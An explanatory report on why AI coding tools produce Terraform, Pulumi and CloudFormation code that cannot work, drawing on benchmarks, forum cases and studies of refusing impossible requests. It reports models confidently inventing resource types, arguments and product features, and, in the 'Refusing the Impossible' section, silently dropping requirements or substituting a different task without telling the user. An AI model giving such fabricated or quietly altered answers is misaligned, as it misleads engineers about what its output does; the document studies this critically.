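# Infrastructure code from AI tools that cannot work, and the time it costs engineers

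## What infrastructure code is and when a configuration cannot work

Infrastructure as code is the practice of describing servers, networks and permissions in text files, which a tool reads to create or change those resources. An engineer who wants a new server adds a few lines to a file and runs a command, instead of clicking through a cloud company's website. Colleagues can review the file, and running it elsewhere produces the same setup.

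Engineers now also ask large language models to write these files. The answers usually look right, but some contain settings that the tool has never had or follow an approach that the platform does not permit, and the wording gives no sign of which parts are wrong. Distinguishing such a configuration from one with an ordinary mistake takes some knowledge of how the tools work.

### A small Terraform configuration

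The usual example is Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp. Kon, Liu and colleagues, in *IaC-Eval* (2024), describe it as the most widely adopted tool of its kind. A complete configuration can be this short:

```hcl
provider "aws" {
  region = "eu-west-1"
}

resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  ami           = "ami-0123456789abcdef0"
  instance_type = "t3.micro"

  root_block_device {
    volume_size = 20
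  }
}
```

The `provider` block configures the provider, a plug-in that turns the file into calls to one platform's programming interface, here that of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The `resource` block specifies one object. Its first quoted word, `aws_instance`, is the resource type, a virtual server, and the second, `web`, is a label that the engineer makes up. The argument `ami` sets the disk image from which the server starts (the value above is a placeholder), and the argument `instance_type` sets the server's size. `root_block_device` is a nested block, a group of arguments within the resource block, and here it sets the size of the disk.

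HashiCorp's *resource block reference* lists a few settings that work on every Terraform resource, such as `count` and `for_each` for making several copies. The provider's developer defines the rest. The provider schema is the complete machine-readable list of resource types, arguments and blocks that a given version of a provider accepts. It also specifies where each argument and block can appear. For example, `volume_size` is valid inside `root_block_device`, but Terraform rejects it directly under `aws_instance` because the schema has no such argument there. An invented element is a resource type, argument or block that a model writes in a place where the schema doesn't have it. Models have many opportunities to invent elements, since Kon and colleagues count over 4,000 Terraform providers and more than 200 services at AWS alone.

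Between runs, Terraform keeps a record called the state, which links `aws_instance.web` in the file to one server in the Amazon account. The backend block sets where the state is stored, either on the engineer's own disk, which is the default, or in shared storage for a team. Engineers use four commands in their daily work. `terraform init` downloads the providers and sets up the backend. `terraform validate` checks the syntax and compares the files with the provider schema, without contacting the cloud platform. `terraform plan` works out which changes would make the real infrastructure match the files, and `terraform apply` carries them out.

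CloudFormation is Amazon's own service, which reads templates in JSON or YAML and keeps a record within AWS of what it created. With the AWS CDK, an engineer writes a program in a language such as Python or TypeScript, and the program generates a CloudFormation template. Pulumi also accepts ordinary programming languages, but its own engine makes the changes and tracks the state. A Kubernetes manifest describes the containers and related objects that should exist on a cluster of machines, and the cluster's software keeps adjusting what runs there until it matches the manifest.

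### How a configuration can be impossible

An infeasible request is a task that nobody can carry out as stated with the named tool, version or platform. A few such requests are impossible everywhere, but more are impossible only in the named version, with the named tool, or by the requested method.

In the HashiCorp forum thread *For_each provider*, the user gilbertgrant wanted to install the same software through two provider configurations and wrote `provider = each.key`, hoping that Terraform would fill in a different provider on each pass. Terraform read `each` as a provider name, looked for `hashicorp/each` in the public registry, and stopped at `init` because no such provider exists there. A reply explained that the link between a resource and its provider is static. Terraform needs that link before it can do anything else with the resource, and needs it again later to destroy the resource.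 Respelling the name would therefore not have fixed the configuration.

**The name exists in another version.** Engineers could once place an `inference_accelerator` block in `aws_ecs_task_definition`, the resource type that describes containers for one of Amazon's container services. The block is valid in version 5.99.1 of the AWS provider, but from version 6.0.0 on, Terraform stops with the message "Blocks of type 'inference_accelerator' are not expected here." In a support article, HashiCorp suggests either pinning the provider to exactly 5.99.1 or deleting the block. HashiCorp calls the block "deprecated" there, which usually means that a feature still works but will be removed later, although version 6 has already removed it. Terraform prints the same message for a block that never existed in any version, so an engineer who sees it cannot tell whether the block was ever valid without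 looking at the provider's upgrade notes.

**The name exists in another tool.** OpenTofu is an open-source offshoot of Terraform. OpenTofu's developers announced the split in August 2023, and the first stable release followed on 10 January 2024, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenTofu Announces General Availability* (2024). The two tools still read nearly the same language, which makes the differences easy to miss. Take this fragment, which sets the backend's region from a named value:

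```hcl
locals {
  region = "us-east-1"
}

terraform {
  backend "s3" {
    region = local.region
  }
}
```

OpenTofu allows variables and locals in a backend block as long as their values resolve during `tofu init`, before the state is available, according to its *Backend Configuration*. Version 1.8 added this feature, which the developers call early evaluation, in July 2024. In Terraform, a backend block cannot refer to input variables, locals or data source attributes, according to HashiCorp's *Backend block configuration overview*. A user in the forum thread *Use variable in S3 backend configuration* tried to build a storage bucket's name from the name of the current workspace and got the error "Variables may not be used here."

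The other well-known difference concerns `for_each` on a provider block. A company that works in a dozen Amazon regions might want to write one provider block and have the tool repeat it for each region. OpenTofu has allowed this since version 1.9. OpenTofu's *Provider Configuration* says that the block needs an `alias` and that each provider instance must stay in the configuration for at least one round of plan and apply after its resources are removed, since OpenTofu cannot otherwise destroy them. Terraform does not have the feature, according to *Using count or for_each in Provider Configuration*, a support note last modified in March 2026 by IBM, which owns HashiCorp. The note explains that Terraform has to configure its providers before it builds the graph of resources, and that it evaluates `for_each` only while walking that graph.

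Even within HashiCorp's own products, whether `for_each` is allowed on a provider depends on the type of file. HashiCorp allows it in the component files of Terraform Stacks, a feature for managing several linked configurations together, but not in ordinary Terraform files. A model can therefore write a line that is valid in a Stacks file but invalid in an ordinary one.

The limits on what works also change between versions. Terraform was at version 1.17.2 on 11 November 2026, and OpenTofu was at 1.13.9 on 5 November. Terraform has relaxed some of its older restrictions. According to HashiCorp's *New in Terraform 1.15*, engineers can now use a variable in the source address of a module (a reusable package of configuration) if they declare the variable as constant. Version 1.17 also allows variables and locals in provider requirements. Releasebot's *Terraform Updates & Release Notes* (2026),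 which reproduces HashiCorp's changelogs, lists no comparable change for backend blocks or for `for_each` on providers in 1.16 or 1.17, so both restrictions appear to remain. OpenTofu 1.13 dropped support for WinRM, a protocol for reaching Windows machines, according to Releasebot's *OpenTofu Release Notes* (2026), but HashiCorp's reference still lists it as a valid connection type.

| Setting | Terraform 1.17 | OpenTofu 1.13 |
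|---|---|---|
| Variable in a `backend` block | No | Yes, if it resolves at `init` |
| `for_each` on a `provider` block | Only in Stacks component files | Yes, together with `alias` |
| `type = "winrm"` in a `connection` block | Yes | No |

**The platform does not offer the function.** A provider can only make the calls that the platform's interface contains. Amazon S3, a storage service, fixes the name of a bucket (a storage container) at creation and has no operation for renaming it. Terraform has an argument for the name, but changing it produces a plan to delete the old bucket and create an empty one under the new name. A newer provider or a different tool cannot fix this, because Amazon would have to add the operation. Similarly, going back to provider 5.99.1 makes `inference_accelerator` valid again in the schema but does not affect whether Amazon still supplies the function behind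 it.

**Two requirements conflict.** `count` and `for_each` both create several copies of a resource, but Terraform does not allow them in the same block. It also does not allow a configuration to contain both a `cloud` block, which connects it to HashiCorp's hosted service, and a `backend` block. These conflicts are easy to overlook, perhaps because each feature is valid on its own and appears in the documentation. The user has to give up one of the two requirements.

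The forum user who wanted a separate bucket for each workspace could have had one without putting a variable in the backend block. Terraform lets an engineer leave arguments out of that block and pass them on the command line, with `terraform init -backend-config="bucket=..."`, or in a separate file. For the dozen regions, IBM suggests a script that writes one provider block per region, or a separate workspace for each region with the region in an environment variable. An engineer who is told only that the request is impossible gives up something they could have had, and if the AI tool instead writes a backend block with a variable in it, the engineer learns that it doesn't work when they run `init`.

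The kinds overlap, as the backend example shows: the variable is impossible in Terraform, possible in OpenTofu, and unnecessary for the purpose in either.

### Impossible, faulty and unsafe

A configuration cannot work if it depends on an element, combination or approach that the given tool, version or platform does not have. To repair it, the engineer must replace that part or change the request. A bug is less serious because everything the configuration needs exists, but the author has made a mistake such as connecting the server to the wrong subnet or forgetting a required argument. Misspellings are a borderline case, because Terraform rejects `instance_typ` with much the same error as it would an invented argument. An engineer can fix that typo by adding one letter, but may search for the correct spelling of an invented argument when none exists.

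Unsafe configurations are a different problem because they do work. The blog tianpan.co (2026) gives the example of a Kubernetes container group that runs with full administrator rights because nobody looked at its security settings. It also points out that a Terraform file can pass `terraform validate` and still "deploy a security disaster". The danger is that the tool does what the file specifies, and even a thorough check for existence would find nothing wrong.

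### How researchers score generated Terraform

A researcher can test an ordinary program by running it and comparing its output with the expected output. Infrastructure code must be deployed before it can be tested this way. Even simple deployments may take from minutes to hours, and a deployment that succeeds may still create the wrong server. Comparing the code's text with a reference solution is not much better. Kon and colleagues found that two common measures of similarity often gave correct and incorrect programs nearly the same scores.

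The IaC-Eval benchmark does not deploy the configurations it evaluates. It consists of 458 prompts for AWS services, which took about 1,720 hours to compile. Each prompt comes with a specification of what the user wants and one example of a correct configuration. The benchmark deliberately includes only tasks that are supposed to have a solution. It can therefore detect when a model invents an element instead of using a real one that would work, but it cannot measure what a model does when no such element exists.

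IaC-Eval marks each configuration in two stages. The first, technical validation, uses `terraform plan` to check that the configuration parses, fits the schema and can get through planning. A configuration that fails counts as wrong. The second, the intent check, tests whether a technically valid configuration does what the user asked. Human experts wrote these tests in Rego, a policy language that companies normally use to enforce rules on their infrastructure. A program called Open Policy Agent then compares the rules with the graph of resources in the plan.

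One of the tasks asks for a database behind a proxy, a component that lets many users share a pool of connections. The prompt mentions a limit on the connection timeout, so the test requires a value between 1,800 and 3,600 seconds, although Amazon treats that setting as optional. The prompt also mentions daily backups, with the morning as an example, but the test checks only that a backup window is present and accepts any hour. The proxy also needs a role that grants it permissions. The test checks that the role exists and that its policy is not empty, but not what the policy contains, so a configuration might pass with permissions that would leave the proxy useless. A valid configuration could also fail, because anything the specification does not list counts as incorrect, and its author may not have thought of every legitimate solution.

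The reference solutions also have problems. In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) ran them and found that 89% passed `terraform init` but only 59% passed `terraform plan`. They attributed the failures to syntax errors, semantic errors and missing packages. For their experiments, they corrected scripts, revised the intent specifications and replaced the live Amazon account with LocalStack, a program that imitates AWS on a local machine. Scores from the original and repaired benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable, even though both use the same 458 tasks.

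The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model's first answer solves. Since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, Kon and colleagues collected 20 answers per task and calculated the chance that a single answer, drawn at random, would be correct. The more general pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If c out of n answers to a task are correct, then

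pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. A model that solves a task in 5 of 20 attempts thus has a pass@1 of 25% on it, and a pass@5 of about 81%. The second figure is only of use to somebody who can pick out the correct answer among the five, and an engineer who turned to the model because the documentation was unclear is seldom in that position.

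## What models invent and why

### Cases that engineers reported

Confluent sells a hosted version of Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs, and its customers can ask an AI assistant about the product. One customer needed Terraform code to let a service account (a login for a program) read and write everything in the schema registry, which stores message formats. The assistant suggested a resource type called `confluent_schema_registry_acl`. In *Confluent AI Assistant is Hallucinating*, J3 told the company that this resource type does not exist and that `confluent_role_binding` had worked.

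The wrong name is a reasonable guess. Confluent's provider does have a `confluent_kafka_acl` for access control lists (ACLs), which set permissions on the message system itself, so an engineer who knew that one might have made the same mistake. A Confluent employee who tried the prompt got the correct answer. Either the assistant's output varied between attempts, or something had changed in the meantime.

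Pulumi had an assistant of its own, Pulumi AI. In the company's community chat, the user nice-sundown-31475 asked it for a web interface on Amazon's API Gateway that would accept calls from pages on other sites. Before some of these calls, a browser sends a preliminary request of the type OPTIONS, and the user did not want to write a function just to answer it. The program that came back contained this construction, shortened here:

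```typescript
new aws.apigateway.Integration("get", {
    restApi: api.id,
    // ...
    integrationResponses: [{ statusCode: "200" }],  // no such property
});
```

In Pulumi, an integration has no `integrationResponses` property. An engineer has to create a separate `IntegrationResponse` resource, which the same program does a few lines later. The property exists in CloudFormation, where responses are defined inside the integration, so the model may have carried it over from there.

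Deleting the property would not have fixed the program. According to the accompanying text, API Gateway would handle OPTIONS requests, but the code defines only a GET method and includes nothing to handle them. The user complained only about the property, which the code editor had highlighted.

Pulumi also published its assistant's answers as web pages, which search engines listed. In February 2024 happy-action-10740 (2024) described the answers as ranging from unhelpful to completely broken, and reported starting to avoid every pulumi.com link in search results. Pulumi employees apologised and said the team behind the pages was looking for a fix. Until the team found one, an engineer could copy an invented property from these pages without using an AI tool.

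A model can also invent a whole product feature. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Terraform Enterprise*, a user wanted short-lived workspaces where developers could try out infrastructure by themselves. ChatGPT described a sandbox feature in Terraform Enterprise, the edition that companies run on their own servers. The user found nothing about it online and wondered whether to ask the platform team. Another member replied that the AI was "definitely messing with you" and, having no alternative to offer, suggested asking HashiCorp how other customers do it. Invented features are harder to catch than invented arguments because engineers can't check them by running code or looking in a schema.

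*The tool is only as good as its training data*, a blog post from March 2026, describes a developer who had to write some Terraform outside their own field and lost more time to the AI tool than it saved. The blogger had a similar experience with earlier models years before. The post doesn't list the errors, so some may have been ordinary bugs. The company HPE makes a Terraform provider for its own cloud software. In its beginner's guide from September, *Writing HPE Terraform with GitHub Copilot*, Lenihan (2026) warns that the coding assistant Copilot can suggest attributes that sound right but are missing from the installed version of the provider.

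People write to a forum when an answer has failed, so these cases give no idea of how often models invent things.

### What GPT-4o got wrong

The most detailed count comes from Nekrasov and colleagues, who ran GPT-4o on all 458 prompts of their repaired IaC-Eval. Technical validation rejected 288 of the scripts, and the intent check rejected another 46. Those 288 had 774 technical errors in total. Half of them had no more than two errors, but one had 17.

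The researchers sorted the errors in two ways, first by the stage at which each error appeared: syntax, schema, runtime (a missing file, for example) or the intent check. Schema errors made up 94.5% of the technical errors, and syntax errors only 1.5%. GPT-4o had evidently learned Terraform's syntax but made mistakes about which resources and arguments the schema allows.

| What GPT-4o did | Errors | Share of 774 |
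|---|---|---|
| Used an argument that the schema does not allow there | 326 | 42.1% |
| Left out a required argument | 140 | 18.1% |
| Added a block that the schema does not allow there | 104 | 13.4% |
| Left out a required block | 64 | 8.3% |
| Used a resource type that does not exist | 44 | 5.7% |
| All other technical errors | 96 | 12.4% |

Unsupported arguments, blocks and resource types add up to 474 errors, about 61% of the total. The true number of inventions may be somewhat higher, because Terraform has no schema for checking the arguments of a resource type it doesn't recognise. A non-existent type with five non-existent arguments therefore produces only one error.

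The second classification sorts the technical errors by what went wrong during generation. The researchers labeled 65.0% of them factual incorrectness (the code contains something invalid, non-existent or outdated), 26.5% incompleteness, 7.0% contextual reasoning failure (parts of the code contradict each other or their surroundings) and 1.5% structural deficit (broken syntax). One researcher assigned the labels and two others reviewed them.

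This second classification mostly renames the first rather than explaining it. An unsupported argument counts as factually incorrect by definition, and a missing argument counts as incomplete. The labels come from the error messages and the generated code, and nobody examined the model's internal workings.

In the two kinds of omission in the table, GPT-4o often left out plain identifiers such as `name`, references to other resources such as `vpc_id` and `subnet_ids`, and small settings such as `enabled`. The researchers found two instances where the provider had only recently made the missing element compulsory. The rest had been compulsory all along.

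### Invented, outdated or in the wrong place

Some of the 474 rejected names may once have been valid. To find out how many were outdated, Nekrasov and colleagues took the resource type and rejected name from each error message and searched the AWS provider's changelogs from June 2017 to April 2025 for entries about that resource type that mention the name. They counted the name as deprecated if such an entry contained the word "deprecated", and as never documented otherwise.

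| Rejected element | Total | Deprecated | Classified as invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 326 | 17 | 309 (94.8%) |
| Blocks | 104 | 2 | 102 (98.1%) |
| Resource types | 44 | 0 | 44 (100%) |

From this they concluded that the great majority of the rejected elements seemingly never existed in any version.

The comparison can't support such a strong conclusion. A changelog lists changes, so it may not mention an argument that a resource type has always had. An entry announcing a new argument usually wouldn't contain the word "deprecated", so the rule would count a real name as invented. The same would happen with an entry that says only "removed".

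The error message that the researchers print as their example illustrates the problem. In it, Terraform rejects the argument `set_identifier` in an `aws_route53_record`, the resource type for an entry in Amazon's domain name service. But `set_identifier` is a real argument of this resource type. The user in the forum thread *Not able to create the route53 weighted record same as aws console* wrote it directly in the resource block, and Terraform created the record. Pulumi's documentation of the equivalent resource also shows it beside the weighted routing policy, which divides traffic between several records. Inside the policy block, the only argument is `weight`, according to OpenFabr's *route53 record*, a copy of the provider's documentation. Most likely, then, GPT-4o wrote the right argument one level too deep:

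```hcl
resource "aws_route53_record" "www" {
  # zone_id, name, type, ttl and records go here
  set_identifier = "replica-1"     # valid

  weighted_routing_policy {
    weight         = 10
    set_identifier = "replica-1"   # "not expected here"
  }
}
```

This remains an inference, because the message names the resource but not the nested block. The comparison with the changelog couldn't identify the block either, since it used only the resource type and the argument's name. A misplaced `set_identifier` still counts as an invented element, but the engineer can fix it by moving one line, so it is a much smaller problem than `confluent_schema_registry_acl`.

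Models make similar mix-ups in other studies. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) had GPT-5.4 study the failures of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model, and write instructions to prevent them. One instruction for `aws_msk_cluster`, a managed Kafka cluster, is to put Prometheus monitoring settings under `open_monitoring`, not `broker_node_group_info`. Presumably the small model had been putting a real setting in the wrong block.

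Misplaced names can also look like outdated ones. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, tested seven models on 17 scenarios and attributed the validation failures of Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models to old provider syntax. One of their examples is a `versioning_configuration` block inside `aws_s3_bucket`, which they describe as removed in version 4 of the AWS provider, but the old block was named `versioning`. `versioning_configuration` belongs to `aws_s3_bucket_versioning`, a separate resource type introduced in version 4. CloudFormation also has a `VersioningConfiguration` property directly on the bucket. The models seem to have combined two designs into a block that no version of the provider ever accepted.

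Nekrasov and colleagues could have run a better test with the schemas of 199 resource types, which they extracted from the provider itself for a later part of their study, on giving the model documentation. Looking up each rejected name in those schemas would have shown whether it exists elsewhere in the same resource type, in another one, or nowhere.

The conclusion is better supported for the 44 resource types, because a resource type cannot be nested one level too deep. Some of them could still be real names, since Terraform also has data sources, which look up existing objects without creating anything, and some names exist only as data sources. For example, a model that writes `aws_iam_policy_document` as a resource has used a real name in an invalid way.

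The low number of deprecated names is also partly due to timing. The AWS provider removes deprecated elements only in major releases. The last major release before the study came out in May 2023, and GPT-4o's training data ended that October, so the model could have learned about the removals. It would do worse against version 6, which removed more elements. In the tests by Vargas and colleagues, 82% of the runs with surviving records used version 6.44.0, because Terraform picks the newest version that the configuration permits. A configuration in old syntax can therefore fail simply because the model did not specify an older provider version.

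Of the 474 rejected elements, 19 were on record as deprecated. The other 455 (96%) include names that never existed, real names in the wrong place, and perhaps a few outdated names that the search missed. The proportions are unknown, so 96% is best read as an upper limit on the share of names that were purely invented.

### Newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, and its counts are out of date. Jouini gave 186 updated IaC-Eval tasks to GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, without documentation, and took one answer per task from each model. `terraform validate` rejected 76 of GPT-4o's configurations and 28 of GPT-5.4's. Those figures include errors other than inventions, but the total could hardly have fallen so far if inventions had stayed as common.

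The kind of error appears to have changed as well. In the tests by Vargas and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 failed validation mostly because the code referred to a resource that it never declared. This is an ordinary bug that an engineer can fix by adding the missing resource. GPT-5.4 also produced circular references between an encryption key and a log group, each of which needed the other to exist first. However, all 17 scenarios concern storage buckets, encryption keys or networks, which have many public examples. A model that rarely invents things in these scenarios may do so more often with an obscure service.

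Models of the same generation differ too. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) reports tests of six models on CloudFormation templates. Claude 3.5 wrote unexpected properties 37 times, while the other five averaged 101. Across all six, such properties were the second most common error at 6.4% of the total, behind parameters without a value at 14.7%. The 6.4% is not comparable with GPT-4o's 42% for arguments in Terraform. The CloudFormation total covers many rounds of correction, in which a model could repeat the same mistake, and it includes formatting complaints and failures from real deployments.

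### Where the names come from

None of these studies traced an invented argument back to the training text behind it. The explanations are inferences from the output, and more than one may be true.

Nekrasov and colleagues suspect that models learn Terraform from examples and see too little of the schemas. Public repositories are full of modules, and the author of a module chooses the names of its inputs. A popular module for Amazon networks has an input `enable_nat_gateway`, which makes it create a gateway through which private servers can reach the internet. The resource type for the network itself has no such argument:

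```hcl
module "network" {
  source             = "terraform-aws-modules/vpc/aws"
  name               = "main"
  cidr               = "10.0.0.0/16"
  enable_nat_gateway = true          # valid input of this module
}

resource "aws_vpc" "main" {
  cidr_block         = "10.0.0.0/16"
  enable_nat_gateway = true          # rejected by Terraform
}
```

The second block is an illustration, not a recorded answer, but it shows how easily a model could mistake a name chosen by a module author for one of Amazon's. Models are also trained to produce text that is likely to follow what came before. A model does not check the schema while writing an argument unless somebody has connected it to a tool for that.

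Models can invent elements even when the prompt includes the schemas. HashiCorp's recorded talk *Scaling Terraform AWS Cloud Control Documentation with LLM* (2026) describes this happening with AWS Cloud Control, a second Terraform provider for Amazon's cloud that generates its resource types automatically. The provider had about 700 resource types, but contributors had written usage examples for only around 200. In early 2024 the speakers put the schemas and Amazon's documentation into long prompts and asked models to write the missing examples. The models still invented elements, which the speakers blamed on a loss of attention over long prompts and the small amount of existing code for this provider. They got much better results once the model could run Terraform on its own drafts.

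The talk gives no count of the inventions, and the models were from early 2024. Still, it suggests that including the correct names in the prompt was not enough to prevent them at that time, at least when the prompt was long.

*The tool is only as good as its training data* attributes the problem to scarce training data. It argues that open-source modules are plentiful, but the configurations in which companies use them are mostly private, so models have few examples to learn from. This explanation fits the Cloud Control provider and the suspicion about modules, since the public code would then be both scarce and untypical. It fits less well with the progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Validation failures fell by nearly two thirds, although companies have presumably not begun to publish their infrastructure code in bulk. Scarce data may make Terraform harder to learn, but it has not stopped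 models from improving.

The invented names suggest a more specific mechanism, in which models borrow names from something similar. `confluent_schema_registry_acl` follows the pattern of a real resource type, `integrationResponses` exists in CloudFormation, and `versioning_configuration` is valid in a related resource type. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* likewise reports that some of the unexpected properties belonged to other Amazon services. Of all the explanations, this one has the most direct support, because anyone can look up where a borrowed name is valid. But it is easy to apply too widely, because Amazon's services alone have many thousands of argument names, and almost any plausible invention will resemble one of them. A fair test would compare the inventions with random combinations of the same words.

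Models may also mix up whole resource types in the same way, although one of the examples is doubtful. The task in one IaC-Eval prompt was to create a serverless managed Kafka cluster with three broker nodes, the servers that store and pass on the messages. GPT-4o used `aws_msk_cluster`, the ordinary kind, and Nekrasov and colleagues concluded that it had failed to distinguish similar resource types. But in the serverless version Amazon manages the brokers and customers cannot set their number, so the prompt's requirements conflict. GPT-4o kept the broker count and dropped the serverless requirement. It should have pointed out the conflict, but its choice doesn't prove that it confused the two types.

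Another explanation is that models are weak on rare facts in general. If so, small models and obscure services should do worst, which fits Jouini's results. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the smaller model, and GPT-4o both had access to documentation and up to three retries. Invented properties were the main error in 27 of Qwen's 69 remaining failures, but in only 2 of GPT-4o's 29. Eight tasks involved Lex, Amazon's chatbot service, whose configuration has deeply nested blocks. Qwen never solved more than one of them in any set-up, while GPT-4o with documentation solved all eight.

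Jouini also reports that the right instructions can make up for some missing knowledge. Invented properties caused 51 of the small model's 102 failures when it received one worked example, and 20 of its 87 failures when it received instructions that GPT-5.4 had written. But the model could search the documentation only in the second set-up, so the improvement may come as much from the search as from the instructions.

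Missing knowledge doesn't explain every case. Confluent's assistant gave both a wrong and a right answer to what was apparently the same question, and Pulumi AI wrote the invented property and the real resource in a single program. A model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations and usually picks one partly at random, so it can miss the correct name even when that name is among the likely ones. Asking again may help in such cases, but if the model never learned the fact, it would only produce another guess.

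### Training that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave an influential explanation of why a model writes down a doubtful name instead of expressing uncertainty. The first half of their argument concerns the initial training on text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern and can't be worked out from other facts. If a certain share of these facts appears only once in the training text, a model that imitates the text faithfully will get at least roughly that share wrong.

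Many Terraform argument names follow a pattern, so a model that guesses `name` or `tags` is usually right. But when a service departs from the pattern, guessing this way produces a wrong name that looks exactly like a correct one.

Grading also encourages models to guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being correct therefore scores better on average than declining to answer. Developers who select models by these scores will end up with models that guess.

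Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. The test announces a confidence threshold t and deducts t / (1 − t) points for each error. A guess then earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75% the penalty is three points, and a model that is 60% sure does better to decline.

Pass@1, the usual scoring method for infrastructure code, gives no credit for flagging uncertainty. A configuration with an invented argument scores zero, and so does a reply that supplies everything else and marks one name as uncertain, although an engineer would much prefer the second.

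There are several objections to treating incentives as the main cause. They can explain why a model answers at all, but not why it answers `confluent_schema_registry_acl` rather than another name. The penalty also works only if the model is more confident in good guesses than in bad ones. The model may be highly confident in an invented name that follows a familiar pattern, and then no threshold would stop it. Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful with the remedy, since users might stop using an assistant that often declines to answer.

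Infrastructure code is easier to check than a fact such as someone's birthday. A model's developer can run `terraform validate` on its answers during training and reward only those that pass, which discourages invention without requiring the model to admit doubt. Such training might be part of why newer models invent less, but it works only for tasks that have a solution. If a request is infeasible, no configuration that does what was asked will pass, so an invented argument and a correct statement that the request can't be met both score zero. Progress on feasible tasks is therefore weak evidence of progress on infeasible ones, which need separate tests.

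## Whether models say that a request cannot be met

Suppose an engineer asks for a Terraform backend block that takes the bucket's name from a variable, which Terraform does not allow. A good answer would point this out and perhaps suggest passing the name on the command line. A model may instead write the block without any caveat. Giving a complete answer to an infeasible request in this way is confident fabrication. Or the model may warn that Terraform might not accept a variable there but write the block anyway, which is hedged compliance. Both blocks fail at `terraform init`, but an engineer who has read the warning knows where to look.

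IaC-Eval can't show how often models do either, because all its tasks are supposed to have a solution. To find out, researchers have to write requests they know are impossible. Three groups did so in 2026, but none used infrastructure code.

### 270 requests with something wrong in them

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 programming requests in six languages. Some ask for things that are theoretically impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others name something that sounds real but doesn't exist, such as the JavaScript package `express-fastrouter`. A smaller group contains misspelled package names, libraries from the wrong language, altered versions of classic exercises, and open tasks where the model could invent something. Each request comes with a note for the grader on what is wrong with it.

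A model could do well on such a test by refusing everything, so the researchers added 91 solvable controls. Each control is an impossible request with a small change that makes it possible, such as replacing a fictional package with a real one.

Seventeen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each answered all 361 requests once. The models had between 6.7 and 671 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the 6,137 answers and agreed with a human grader on 94% of a sample of 138. An answer counted as a refusal if it said that the request could not be met, even if it also offered a real alternative. But if it still supplied the impossible code, it counted as a fabrication.

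The models fabricated in 54% of their answers to the 270 requests and refused in 31%. The remaining 15% were sound answers without a refusal, such as code that used the correct spelling of a misspelled package. Most of these were presumably answers to the smaller group of requests, many of which have a reasonable solution. Without that group, the share of fabrications is a little over 60%. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest fabrication rate at 23%, and CodeLlama 7B the highest at 90%.

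Only one of the models' 1,547 answers to the controls was a wrongful refusal. Models could probably decline much more often before users found it a nuisance, but the controls were simple and may not show when that would happen.

Of the fabrications, 66% were confident and 19% were hedged. In another 13%, the model solved a different task or dropped a requirement without telling the user, which Dasu and colleagues call task substitution. About four in five fabrications therefore came without a warning. These shares are less certain than the overall rates because Opus and the human grader agreed on the type of behaviour in only 67% of 42 cases.

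The confident answers often contain detail that readers take as a sign of real documentation, so engineers cannot reliably judge them by how thorough they are. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, responded to a request about the fictional package `dotenv-vault-lite` with an install command, a list of options and a security tip. gpt-oss 120B wrote that a fictional compiler flag worked only in the experimental version of the compiler, and added a table of symptoms and fixes. MiniMax-M3 attributed a fictional package for cleaning up web input to Microsoft.

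### Why larger models still accept invented names

The largest models did much better than the smallest on theoretical impossibilities, but only somewhat better on names that do not exist. The table shows how often each group fabricated.

| Size of model | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible names that do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters (4 models) | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% |
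| 80 billion and above (5 models) | 32% | 61% |

Dasu and colleagues did not test the reason for this difference, but training data is a plausible explanation. Many textbooks explain why counting distinct items exactly takes more memory as the number of items grows, and a model that has learned this rule can apply it to new requests. No such rule shows that `express-fastrouter` doesn't exist, and hardly anybody writes about nonexistent packages. The model would have to infer that the package doesn't exist from the name's absence from its training data. That is weak evidence, because many obscure packages are absent too, as is every package released after the data ended. Misspellings are easier, since the model has learned the correct name well, and models fabricated in only 14% of those cases.

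Model size may explain less of the difference than the table suggests. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, while all of the largest came out in 2025 or 2026, so the comparison is also between old and new training methods. The researchers also ran every model up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form, which may have made those models worse. The best comparison is between gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, which share a training recipe. Both fabricated on 46% of all requests. The larger one was slightly better on theory (26% against 30%) and no better on names (80% against 79%). Even this pair isn't ideal, because the larger model uses only slightly more parameters than the smaller one for any given word. But Gemma 4 31B, a model from 2026, fabricated on 29% of the requests, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which has more than twenty times as many parameters, fabricated on 53%.

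MiniMax-M3 did far better on nonexistent names than any other large model, with a rate of 31%. It also reasons at great length before it answers. On 28 of the 361 requests, eight of them solvable, it used up its limit of 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without giving an answer. When the researchers raised the limit to 131,072 tokens, it finished 23 of the 28.

Some infeasible infrastructure requests resemble the well-known impossibilities that better models learn to recognise. For example, HashiCorp documents the ban on variables in backend blocks, and users complain about it in forums. Other requests, such as one for the resource type `confluent_schema_registry_acl`, are more like requests for fictional packages. Of the study's 24 subcategories, fictional system integrations are probably the nearest to infrastructure work, and models fabricated answers to 86%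 of these requests. Only Rust packages (87%) and packages for npm, the JavaScript registry (94%), had higher rates. Each subcategory has at most 20 requests, so the 86% is a rough figure.

The rate also varied a lot between programming languages, and was only 33% for nonexistent Java interfaces. It is hard to guess where Terraform would fall in this range. A provider schema is a closed list and much shorter than npm's registry, but far fewer people write about its obscure entries than about popular Java classes.

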